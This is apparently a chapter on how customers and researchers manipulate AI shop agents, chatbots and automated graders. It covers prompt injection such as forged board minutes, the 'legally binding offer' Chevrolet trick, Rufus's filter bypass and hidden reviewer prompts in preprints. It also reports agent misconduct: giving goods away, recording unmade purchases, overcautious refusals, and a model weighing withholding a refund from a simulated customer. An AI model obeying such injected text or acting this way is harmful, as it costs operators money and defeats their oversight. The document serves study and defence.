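Long's forged board minutes dealt with who had the right to decide, so she didn't need to persuade Cash that free snacks were good business. Neither agent had a reliable way to tell a real board from an invented one. They received both the system prompt and the forged minutes as text, which is the same problem that makes prompt injection hard to prevent.

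Accounts of the loss differ. Stern writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red after giving away the PlayStation, the fish and the wine in the first part of the trial. The *Journal*'s description of her video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The OECD's entry *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* puts it at over $1,000, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is hardly separate evidence. The *Journal* later returned the PlayStation, which might explain the lower figure, although none of these sources gives that explanation.

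Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius might have gone wrong because messages filled its context window, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. This explanation fits Long's success after 140 messages better than Barry's, which took one false claim, though Claudius already had a long history of other people's messages when Barry made that claim. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic gives its ordinary users.

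### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened businesses that serve the public, including a café in Stockholm whose AI agent first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, company co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) reports that this agent accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount. He gives this kind of behaviour as one reason Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

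The new agent was much harder to manipulate but may have refused too much. When an influencer who claimed 17,000 followers offered to promote the café in return for something free, the agent refused, though Petersson thought the exchange could have been worth making. The café's results seemed to improve after the change, but this is weak evidence for comparing the models, because Gemini had run the café during the unusual publicity of its opening.

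The company's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its agent recently put monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, according to the Observer. Rent alone is $7,500, so the shop would lose money even if no customer tricked it.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial closer to the *Journal*'s. Andon Labs gave about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, and the journalists immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor had an AI write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and presented the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too.

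This looks like progress since Long's forged minutes, but the two tests may not have been equally hard. Petersson was relieved that people couldn't easily get illegal goods from an AI, which suggests that the letter was meant to obtain something forbidden. Even the first Claudius refused such orders. Long had asked for ordinary snacks for free, which a model's safety training doesn't mark as dangerous. Vendo's clearest failure came when dozens of requests arrived at once, and it had little to do with deception. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

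These are all single incidents, so they show what can happen but not how often. Petersson describes how Andon Labs can measure frequency by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and letting the copy continue in simulation as many times as needed. The company has tried this on a radio station whose agent had agreed to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A similar replay of the 99% discount would show whether Gemini's answer was typical.

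### Strange offers for coffee beans

Researchers at Microsoft had two AI agents negotiate over coffee beans thousands of times to measure how often agents accept a bad deal. They had previously built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where AI agents trade with one another. Huang, Payne and colleagues write in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that prompt injection worked well in that market against smaller models such as GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. In networks of agents, stronger models also had trouble, and a single malicious message could spread through more than 100 agents.

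In the coffee experiment, the seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Each agent tries to maximise its cash plus the value it places on its beans, so the seller starts with 40 and the buyer with 30. If they trade *n* beans at a price of *p* dollars each, they end with:

seller: 40 + *n*(*p* − 4)

buyer: 30 + *n*(8 − *p*)

The buyer and seller both gain at any price between $4 and $8. Selling five beans at $6 each leaves the seller with 50 and the buyer with 40. Selling ten at $2 each leaves the seller with only 20 and the buyer with 90. The researchers count a deal as a loss only when an agent would have done better to walk away. For the seller, that means any price below $4, so a poor bargain such as $4.10 does not count.

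To get unusual negotiating strategies, researchers had a language model write about twelve from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, roughly 30,000 in all. The articles covered topics from negotiation to the history of Aboriginal Australians. GPT-5 then played the buyer and used these strategies against three different sellers. In some negotiations it cited an imaginary treaty that limited the price of beans, and in others it claimed that its payment software could not go any higher.

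GPT-5 as the seller took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without special strategies, neither side took a loss. That difference is unlikely to be luck, because if the loss rate without the strategies were also 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 negotiations would be below 1%.

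Huang and colleagues think the strategies work because they are so odd. In their view, safety training and human red teams concentrate on tricks that fool people, so an agent has not learned how to respond to an imaginary coffee treaty and goes along with it to be helpful. This is plausible, but the published figures do not test it, because they compare strange strategies only with no strategy. The researchers say that agents resisted familiar tactics, but they give no loss rate for those tactics.

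The low averages for GPT-5 and Gemini may also hide a much worse case, as KataGo's win rate did. A loss rate of 0.5% could mean that one strategy in 200 works every time, and a buyer who found that strategy could keep using it.

### An opponent that learned from its profits

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had an opponent search for such strategies. They wrote several versions of the opponent's instructions and had each version play against a fixed target agent. They then kept the most profitable versions, produced variations on those, and repeated the process. The opponent, always GPT-5.2, got no list of attacks to try, and profit was the only criterion for keeping a version.

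In one of their four games, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. Each has private costs of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points of profit between them, and an even split gives each player a profit of 20. Either can refuse and get zero. An attacker who makes a profit of more than 40 has therefore talked the target into a loss. The table gives average profits over 20 games per model. The last column shows the target's result after a defence described below.

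| Target model | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the profit. Afterwards it took 95 of the 100 points from GPT-OSS-120B, which was left with 5 points to cover costs of 30. An agreement should leave the two players with 40 points between them, but the figures for GPT-5.2 add up to only 26. That would fit if GPT-5.2 refused in seven of the 20 games and lost about 20 points in each of the other thirteen. If so, it often recognised a bad offer but did badly when it didn't.

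The researchers emphasise that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible-sounding constraints, not on jailbreaks, and that many of its messages would look harmless to a security filter. But the examples they print include lies about the rules, like Barry's invented policy and Long's forged minutes. In one, the attacker gives a false account of how the game calculates profit. In another, it poses as the official in charge of an auction and threatens a penalty for high bids. In a third, which the researchers themselves label prompt injection, it poses as the testing software. A human reader could recognise these messages as fraud, even though they contain no suspicious code and ask for nothing dangerous.

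To defend the models, the researchers selected the games with the worst losses, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a few short rules, and added these to its instructions. All six targets then made an average profit of 1.6 to 9.3 points against the same attacker, still far below an even split. As in Go, an attack that adapts to the defence is the harder test. Wang, Politi and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules mostly hold up against a newly optimised attacker, but that some targets need further rounds of training.

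### How much the invitation to misbehave explains

The rate at which Claudius lost money is a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would lose, because Project Vend's customers were unusual. Anthropic's employees work with language models every day, and many enjoyed tricking this one. The *Journal*'s reporters knew that they were there to test it. Andon Labs says that people usually try to fool its machines several times a day, and accepts that this may make the trials less realistic. People who ask a colleague's experiment for free crisps also risk nothing, whereas a shopper who forges board minutes could face a fraud charge.

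But the invitation affects how many people attack more than whether an attack works. Asking for a discount takes no expertise, and a public shop may have thousands of customers who would like one. Anthropic's employees stopped haggling when it became boring, but someone who resells the goods has a reason to continue. The café in Stockholm was open to the public when its agent agreed to the 99% discount. The two laboratory studies had no mischievous colleagues because programs did the bargaining, but agents may behave differently in a simulation. Petersson mentions a test in which Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund on the grounds that the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

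Anthropic did not add new filters to detect jailbreaks or train a model specifically for shopkeeping in either phase, so the results do not prove that such shops cannot be protected. New filters might have stopped Long's Soviet role-play, but they would probably have been less useful against a polite request for a discount code, which looks just like a legitimate one. Safeguards that a human shop would have, such as showing the cost of each item and checking prices before quoting them, helped with those requests. These safeguards were still instructions and information for a model that customers could talk to, whereas conversation cannot change a minimum price enforced by the checkout software.

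## Customer-service chatbots talked into discounts and free work

Most customer-service chatbots control far less than Claudius did. They answer questions on a company's website but can't send out goods or change what the checkout charges. A customer who talks one of them into a discount therefore saves money only if the company honours it or a court makes the company pay. Other people don't want the company's products and use its chatbot as a free general assistant.

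### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was browsing the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, when he saw that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. To find out how general the chatbot was, he asked it to write some Python code, and it did. He posted screenshots on X, which according to Upworthy brought many other people to the dealer's site to play with the chatbot.

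One of them, Chris Bakke, used the simplest form of direct prompt injection. He told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which cost over $76,000 fully loaded, and gave his maximum budget as one dollar. The chatbot accepted and called the deal legally binding.

He didn't get the Tahoe. The dealer shut the chatbot down, and the chat function that later replaced it apparently doesn't negotiate. Marketing Brew's *Social media trends wrap it up and put a bow on it* (2023), written that same week, mentions several people posting similar tricks and leaves their legal effect an open question.

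### An hour of bargaining over a hypothetical order

On 6 February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on a Reddit forum. The anonymous post is the only source for what happened. The business had used a chatbot for over six months to answer basic questions outside working hours. The owner said a customer had spent about an hour with it and persuaded it to offer a large discount.

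According to King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026), which retells the post, the customer first tested the chatbot's arithmetic and praised its answers, then asked about discounts on a hypothetical order. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and, after more persuasion, raised the discount to 80%. It had little reason to refuse, since a hypothetical discount costs nothing, but the customer then treated the code and the discount as real.

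The code was not in the shop's system, and the checkout rejected it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* says the customer then paid a deposit on the order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, which was for more than £8,000. The customer threatened to go to the small claims court unless the owner honoured it. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* says the customer gave the owner three days to reply. Nobody has reported whether a claim followed.

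The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer would have paid £1,600, so a £2,000 loss would mean the materials cost £3,600. That cost is believable for an £8,000 order, but it doesn't confirm the story.

### Free use of a shop's language model

Companies generally pay for a chatbot's language model by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The Chevrolet dealer therefore paid a little for White's request for code, which had nothing to do with cars. Some people now regularly use company chatbots this way to avoid paying for an AI subscription.

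The main example is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Fast Company reports that in late 2025 Reddit users worked out that Rufus ran on Claude and that Amazon was using a simple keyword filter to keep people from using it for anything but shopping. Such a filter can miss a request that avoids those keywords. The users said they got past it by out-arguing Rufus or telling it to stop refusing. They then had free access to a premium language model through the Amazon app.

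These are the users' own claims, but researchers at Lasso Security also found that Amazon's Rufus would answer almost any question. In one test, it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but then gave a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals.

Security specialist Nik Kale estimates that a normal customer-service exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request more than 2,000, according to the trade publication CIO, as quoted by SoylentNews. The coding request therefore costs at least seven to ten times as much. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the normal exchange costs about a quarter of a cent and the coding request about two cents.

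The effect on the operator's bill depends on how many people do it. If a normal session uses 250 tokens, a coding session uses 2,000, and *s* is the share of coding sessions, the average session uses:

250 × (1 − *s*) + 2,000 × *s* tokens

If 1% of sessions are for coding, the average rises to 267.5 tokens and the bill rises by 7%. If 10% are for coding, the average rises to 425 tokens and the bill rises by 70%. The increase would be smaller if the count included the system prompt, which the model processes in both kinds of session, and larger if people used the chatbot for long programming jobs.

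*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), the CIO article, also warns of "denial of wallet" attacks, in which an attacker floods a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up the bill. It says that every way of locking down a chatbot has drawbacks. Limiting each answer to 300 tokens, for example, would also cut short a careful explanation of how to return a faulty product. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a reply published a day later, suggests that companies may do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving their customers. Ignoring them is reasonable when one session in a hundred is for coding, but much less so when a company faces a deliberate flood of requests.

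### Screenshots from Chipotle and McDonald's

In March 2026 people shared a screenshot that appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot, writing Python code for a customer before taking a food order. Sally Evans, Chipotle's external communications manager, told CIO that someone had photoshopped the image, and that Pepper doesn't use generative AI and can't write code. *linked list Memes* shared the image as a joke and took it as a sign of how good chatbots had become.

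A nearly identical story about McDonald's followed. Users claimed that its chatbot would debug programs and save them the $20 a month that Claude costs. A summary by Grok, X's chatbot, presented the story as fact and reported that it had 1.6 million views. Fast Company's unnamed source said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent.

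Both companies have an interest in denying such stories, but Chipotle's denial is stronger. A named employee made a specific claim about how Pepper works, which could embarrass the company if it were false. The McDonald's denial is anonymous and gives no technical reason why the exploit would be impossible. However, the Instagram posts about McDonald's all used the same image as proof, so the number of posts doesn't strengthen the evidence.

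People found the stories easy to believe because the weakness is real, as Rufus shows. The Chipotle picture may also have influenced the discussion of costs. Kale's example of an expensive request is reversing a linked list, a standard programming exercise and the same one Pepper appears to do in the picture. His token estimate doesn't depend on the picture being genuine, but it is for an imagined request, not a loss measured at a restaurant.

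The evidence for the Chevrolet dealer story is better than for the British one. White and Bakke gave their names, other people tried the same chatbot, and the dealer took it down. The British story has no named shop or customer, and its many retellings all come from one post. King of Computer Media's headline called the small shop an e-commerce giant.

### A passenger who believed the chatbot

Lawyers cite Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada more than any other case when a chatbot gets something wrong, although Moffatt did not exploit the chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. He bought two full-price tickets and applied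 within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. This required him to show that:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care;
- what the chatbot told him was untrue or misleading;
- Air Canada had been negligent in letting it say so;
- he reasonably relied on it;
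- he lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It seems to have made two C$10 mistakes in its calculation, which left him C$20 short. His tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also put the reduced price of the outward flight at C$474.23, although the fare, charges and tax it listed add up to C$464.23.

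The decision is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other law academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared airline might have done better. Lawyers still turn to the decision. For example, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha expect South African courts to reason similarly, although no reported case there has tested the question.

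### Whether a chatbot can commit a company to a deal

Damages for negligent misrepresentation put a customer back where he would have been without the false statement, whereas a contract entitles him to what the other side promised. Bakke lost nothing by relying on the chatbot, so he would get nothing for misrepresentation, but an enforceable contract would be worth about $76,000 to him.

A company can make a contract through an employee's informal messages. Afik & Co. (2026), a law firm, summarises a case in which a telecommunications company's sales representative agreed terms with a consumer by text message. The company later emailed a summary with extra charges. The court held that the text messages were a binding contract and that the consumer's silence did not change its terms.

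A Chinese court, by contrast, refused to enforce an AI system's promise to pay a user. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that he lost because an AI system has no legal capacity and cannot express a legally recognised intention. Sixth Tone adds that the developer had not authorised the system to speak for it. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm, neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

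The Hangzhou ruling concerned a general AI application that its developer had not set up to offer compensation. A shop that uses a chatbot to deal with customers gives it a more definite role. Hinojosa argues that the rule of apparent authority should bind such a shop to its chatbot's promises. Under that rule, a business answers for an agent's promise if the business led a reasonable customer to think the agent could make it. She points out that the business chooses the chatbot and can supervise it, while customers can't tell which of its promises are authorised.

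A 2026 dispute at BMW Toronto could have tested this with an honest customer. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell back his 2021 BMW X3, and "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. Carscoops reports that he did not know Quinn was an AI chatbot. The dealer withdrew the offer, calling it a mistake, and, according to the dealers' association UCDA, offered C$20,000 instead. It honoured the original offer after press coverage.

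UCDA believes there was no contract, because Giacomelli asked for more instead of accepting the first offer. But The Autopian reports that Quinn called Giacomelli's counteroffer of C$28,000 reasonable and suggested that he come in to settle the deal that day. A court would have had to decide whether Quinn's reply was an acceptance or an invitation to keep talking. The offer itself was plausible enough for an honest seller to believe, and *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) calls it quite reasonable.

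### Customers who know the price is a mistake

Suppose a shop assistant means to quote £200 for a coat but writes £20. A customer who knows this can't hold the shop to the lower price. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, because only one side is mistaken. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal explained the rule in detail and applied it to trades that computers made without any person reviewing them.

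In Singapore, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term such as the price and the other side actually knew. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. Under equity, a body of law that courts developed to correct unfair results, a court can also set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and took unconscionable advantage of it.

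In April 2017 Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and its market ran short of offers. Its software then calculated that two traders might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price was about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04, and it came from B2C2, a trading company whose software offered ether at that price whenever it had too little market data. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

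B2C2 won its contract claim even though the price was about 250 times too high. The court held that the traders' mistake was about how well the exchange would work, which was not a term of their contracts with B2C2. It added that even if the mistake had been about a term, B2C2 would have won because it lacked the required knowledge of the mistake. The software was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output, and the judges therefore looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he set the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions.

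Four judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented, and Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) describes his approach to algorithmic trading as different from theirs. The majority refused to imagine the traders meeting face to face and asking each other whether the price was right, because the traders had chosen to let their programs trade without such a check.

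### The one-dollar car and the 80% discount

No court appears to have ruled on a promise that someone deliberately talked a chatbot into making. The reasoning in *Moffatt* and *Quoine* suggests how such a case might go, though neither decision binds courts in California or England.

Bakke's claim to the Tahoe would be very weak. He dealt with the dealer's chatbot himself, so a court could consider what he knew without having to examine a programmer's intentions. He had told the chatbot to agree to everything and had supplied the words about a binding offer, so he could hardly argue that he thought the dealer meant to sell a $76,000 car for a dollar. He couldn't rely on apparent authority either, since it protects only customers who reasonably believe that the agent has authority to make the deal.

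Bakke might cite *Quoine* to argue that the dealer was mistaken only about how its chatbot would behave, not about a term of the contract. But in *Quoine* both sides accepted that the trading programs had worked as intended, while the dealer never intended its chatbot to let customers tell it what to agree to. The Singapore court also based the whole rule on the idea that a person who knows the other side doesn't mean a term can't treat it as agreed. That applies to Bakke whether or not the dealer's error counts as a mistake about the price.

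The 80% discount is a closer case, because shops sometimes offer large discounts and the customer had a code. The Singapore judges thought that English courts probably don't accept the rule from equity. If so, the owner would have to show that the customer actually knew the offer was a mistake. A judge could infer that knowledge from the circumstances, including the hour of persuasion and the move from a hypothetical order to a real one. The rejected code is stronger evidence, because the shop's own checkout had refused the discount before the customer paid the deposit.

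All of this depends on the owner's account. The customer might say, for example, that he took the rejection for a technical fault. A customer who asked once, got a code for 25% off and saw the checkout accept it would have a much better claim, because he would have had no reason to doubt that the shop meant to offer the discount.

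## Students, job applicants and authors who write for the machine that scores them

Schools, employers and academic conferences use AI systems to score people's work. These scores often take effect without anyone checking them, whereas a shop can refuse to honour a discount that its chatbot invented.

A writer can raise a score by adding whatever the program measures, such as length or rare words, without improving the work. If the scorer is a language model, the writer can instead hide a request for a high mark in the document, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

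### Nonsense essays with top marks

Ellis Page, who developed automatic essay marking in the 1960s, was open about its use of proxies. A computer could not tell whether a writer had chosen apt words, but it could count how many of them were missing from a list of common words, and better writers tend to use rarer ones. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that marking programs have hardly moved beyond this. His main example is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Its second version judged vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and development by the number and length of the paragraphs. Most such programs add up their measurements:

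score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a measurement, such as average word length. The designers choose the weights *w* so that the totals match, as closely as possible, the marks human readers gave a large set of student essays. In those essays, length and rare words were correlated with good writing, but a student can write a long essay with rare words without writing well.

In 2014 Perelman and three students from MIT and Harvard spent four weeks building the BABEL Generator, a program to test essay-marking software. It turns one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish. The essays got high scores from all four marking programs they could access. Perelman then paid to submit 38 essays to e-rater through ETS's practice website for the GRE. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. One of the top essays, about theatre, also discusses neurons, gamma rays and pendulums.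 Length mattered a lot, since 14 of the 16 top essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit. The Gettysburg Address, at 271 words, got only 2s and 3s from several early marking programs.

None of these essays could have got anyone into graduate school, because on the real GRE a person also marks each essay. If the program's score is close to the person's, the final mark is the average of the two. Otherwise a second person marks the essay and the program's score is not used. Padding a sensible essay is more likely to work. If the padding raises the program's score by half a point and the two scores are still close, the final mark rises by a quarter of a point.

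ETS's research gives some idea of how much students gain. In one study, its researchers replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer and rarer ones, and scores rose only modestly. Perelman objects that this is just ten words in a 200-word essay. In another study, e-rater gave test takers from mainland China over half a point more than human readers did on one of the GRE essays. The researchers suggested that this might be due to coaching schools, which have students memorise long passages that a person would recognise as off topic. But Perelman notes that e-rater also misses many mistakes with "a" and "the", which could raise the same students' scores without any gaming.

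ETS researchers responded to BABEL with a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it can flag BABEL's essays without adversely affecting a large set of essays written in good faith. They add that BABEL is only one way of gaming the program. Perelman replies that no student can run BABEL in an examination room, so the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, while a coached student's padded essay would almost certainly get past it. E-rater also still gives marks for the features that BABEL supplies. Perelman points out that a newer version gave BABEL's essays 3 to 5 points out of 6, and that in one set of 20,000, about three-quarters got a 5.

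### Full marks for keywords and for empty answers

Perelman knew from published research what e-rater measured, but a family in Los Angeles worked out how another marking program behaved from the speed of its marking. In 2020 Lazare Simmons, aged 12, got 50% for his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, he told his mother, Dana, that the mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and she realised that no teacher could have read them.

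She found by trial and error that the program checked for keywords. Her son began writing two full sentences followed by every word that might be relevant, and got 100% on every assignment. The Independent quotes her as saying that he went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Another student listed keywords when they didn't know the answer, and found that this usually worked. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box, presumably because the question contained the expected words.

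More than 20,000 US schools were using Edgenuity six months into the pandemic, so many pupils could have used the trick, although short answers were only a small part of their work. The evidence comes from pupils' and parents' own accounts, which don't show how often the trick worked. Instant marks made the weakness easy to find, because a pupil could try a guess and see the result within a second instead of waiting a week for a teacher's mark.

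Language models can also give credit to responses that only look like answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare responses with a correct answer. The models often accepted responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a typical opening phrase from a worked solution. The researchers then trained a model on examples of these responses, which made it much better at rejecting them. As with BABEL, this addresses a known trick, but students could try others.

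### When candidates respond to the pass mark

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their behaviour in response to the rule. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat it as a game in which the designer moves first. The designer publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 to the people it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. A person has features *x*, such as the length and vocabulary of her essay, and can change them to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). If acceptance is worth *g* to her, she chooses the *x*′ that maximises:

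*g* · *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Someone the rule would reject therefore changes her features if a change that costs less than *g* would get her accepted. The designer wants the decisions on *x*′ to match what people deserved based on their original *x*. A rule that fits past data perfectly may do badly at this, because the people in the data had not yet responded to it.

Suppose a program marks essays out of 100, and a school wants to pass the pupils whose ordinary writing scores at least 60. There are five pupils at every mark from 40 to 79, so 100 of the 200 deserve to pass. Each pupil would work up to 21 hours for a pass. Memorising rare words takes two hours for each extra mark and doesn't improve their writing. A pupil will therefore memorise enough words to gain up to ten marks, which takes 20 hours, but not eleven, which takes 22. However, one of the five pupils at each mark refuses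 to do this or has never heard of it.

| Ordinary mark | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | All fail | All fail |
| 50–59 | The 40 who game pass, 10 fail | All fail |
| 60–69 | All pass | The 40 who game pass, 10 fail |
| 70–79 | All pass | All pass |

A pass mark of 60 lets through 40 pupils who should fail. The school can keep them out by raising the mark to 70, because even a pupil at 59 would then need eleven extra marks. But the ten honest pupils who score between 60 and 69 would fail, although they write well enough to pass. The school would make ten mistakes instead of 40, so the change looks worthwhile. If fewer than half of the pupils gamed the test, though, the school would make more mistakes at 70 than at 60.

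A count of mistakes leaves out the work that successful pupils had to do to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden of a rule as the average effort deserving people need to be accepted. In the example, this burden is zero at a pass mark of 60. At a pass mark of 70, a pupil whose ordinary mark is 60 needs 20 hours of memorising, one at 69 needs two, and those at 70 or above need none. The average over all deserving pupils is 5.5 hours. Milli's group proved that, under their model's assumptions, an institution that makes its rule more accurate against gaming always increases this burden. The increase is smaller for groups that can game the rule with less effort. For pupils with a tutor who halves the time needed per mark, the average burden would be 2.75 hours instead of 5.5.

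Perelman has the same worry about e-rater. ETS tells candidates that the GRE essays mainly test critical thinking and analytical writing. Perelman expects poorer students to believe this, while richer ones pay for coaching in what the program measures.

When gaming is easier for some pupils than others, no pass mark can treat everyone correctly. Suppose every pupil games the test whenever that would earn them a pass, and that pupils with a tutor can gain 20 marks while the others can gain ten. At a pass mark of 75, a tutored pupil whose ordinary mark is 55 passes, while an untutored one at 64 fails. A lower pass mark would let in more undeserving tutored pupils, and a higher one would shut out more deserving untutored ones. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Impacts of Strategic Manipulation*, showed that in their model such errors generally occur when gaming is harder for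 one group.

They also found that a subsidy that makes it easier for the disadvantaged group to raise their scores can leave both groups worse off. When most pupils have no tutor, the school in the example makes the fewest mistakes with a pass mark of 70. If it then gives everyone free tutoring, all pupils can gain 20 marks, and the school can pass exactly the pupils it wants by raising the pass mark to 80. But a previously untutored pupil at 65 now has to spend 15 hours on rare words instead of ten, and one at 75 has to spend five hours instead of none. Pupils who already had tutors need ten more marks to pass.

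### Gaming and getting better

Memorising rare words raises a pupil's score without improving her writing. She could also raise her score by learning to write better, which is what the school wants. Suppose this takes three hours per mark. Memorising takes only two, so everyone memorises. If the school changes the program so that rare words count for half as much, memorising takes four hours per mark and learning to write becomes the faster way to pass. Pupils who are up to six marks short will then spend up to 18 hours learning to write, and the school can leave the pass mark at 60 because they will deserve to pass.

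Making the short cut less rewarding is therefore better than raising the mark, but the designer has to know which measurements people can raise without improving, and this is often disputed. Perelman describes Paul Deane's view that long essays show fluency, which frees a writer to concentrate on the argument. Perelman answers that candidates have 30 minutes for each GRE essay, so length partly measures typing speed. If both are partly right, a student who practises producing text quickly is both gaming the program and improving.

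### Hidden text in papers and résumés

Before a conference or journal accepts a research paper, other researchers usually review it and recommend whether to publish. Many venues forbid reviewers to use language models for this, but some reviewers do it anyway. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science. The instructions were requests for praise, one to three sentences long, in white or extremely small text that a human reader would not notice.

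Seventeen is a minimum, since the journalists counted only what they found in one archive. Such text was also unusually easy to find there, because anyone can download the source files of many of the archive's papers, as the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains, whereas a conference usually receives only the finished PDF.

*Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) calls the practice an obvious extension of hiding instructions in résumés. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that the researcher Arvind Narayanan had already shown in early 2023 that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot state false information.

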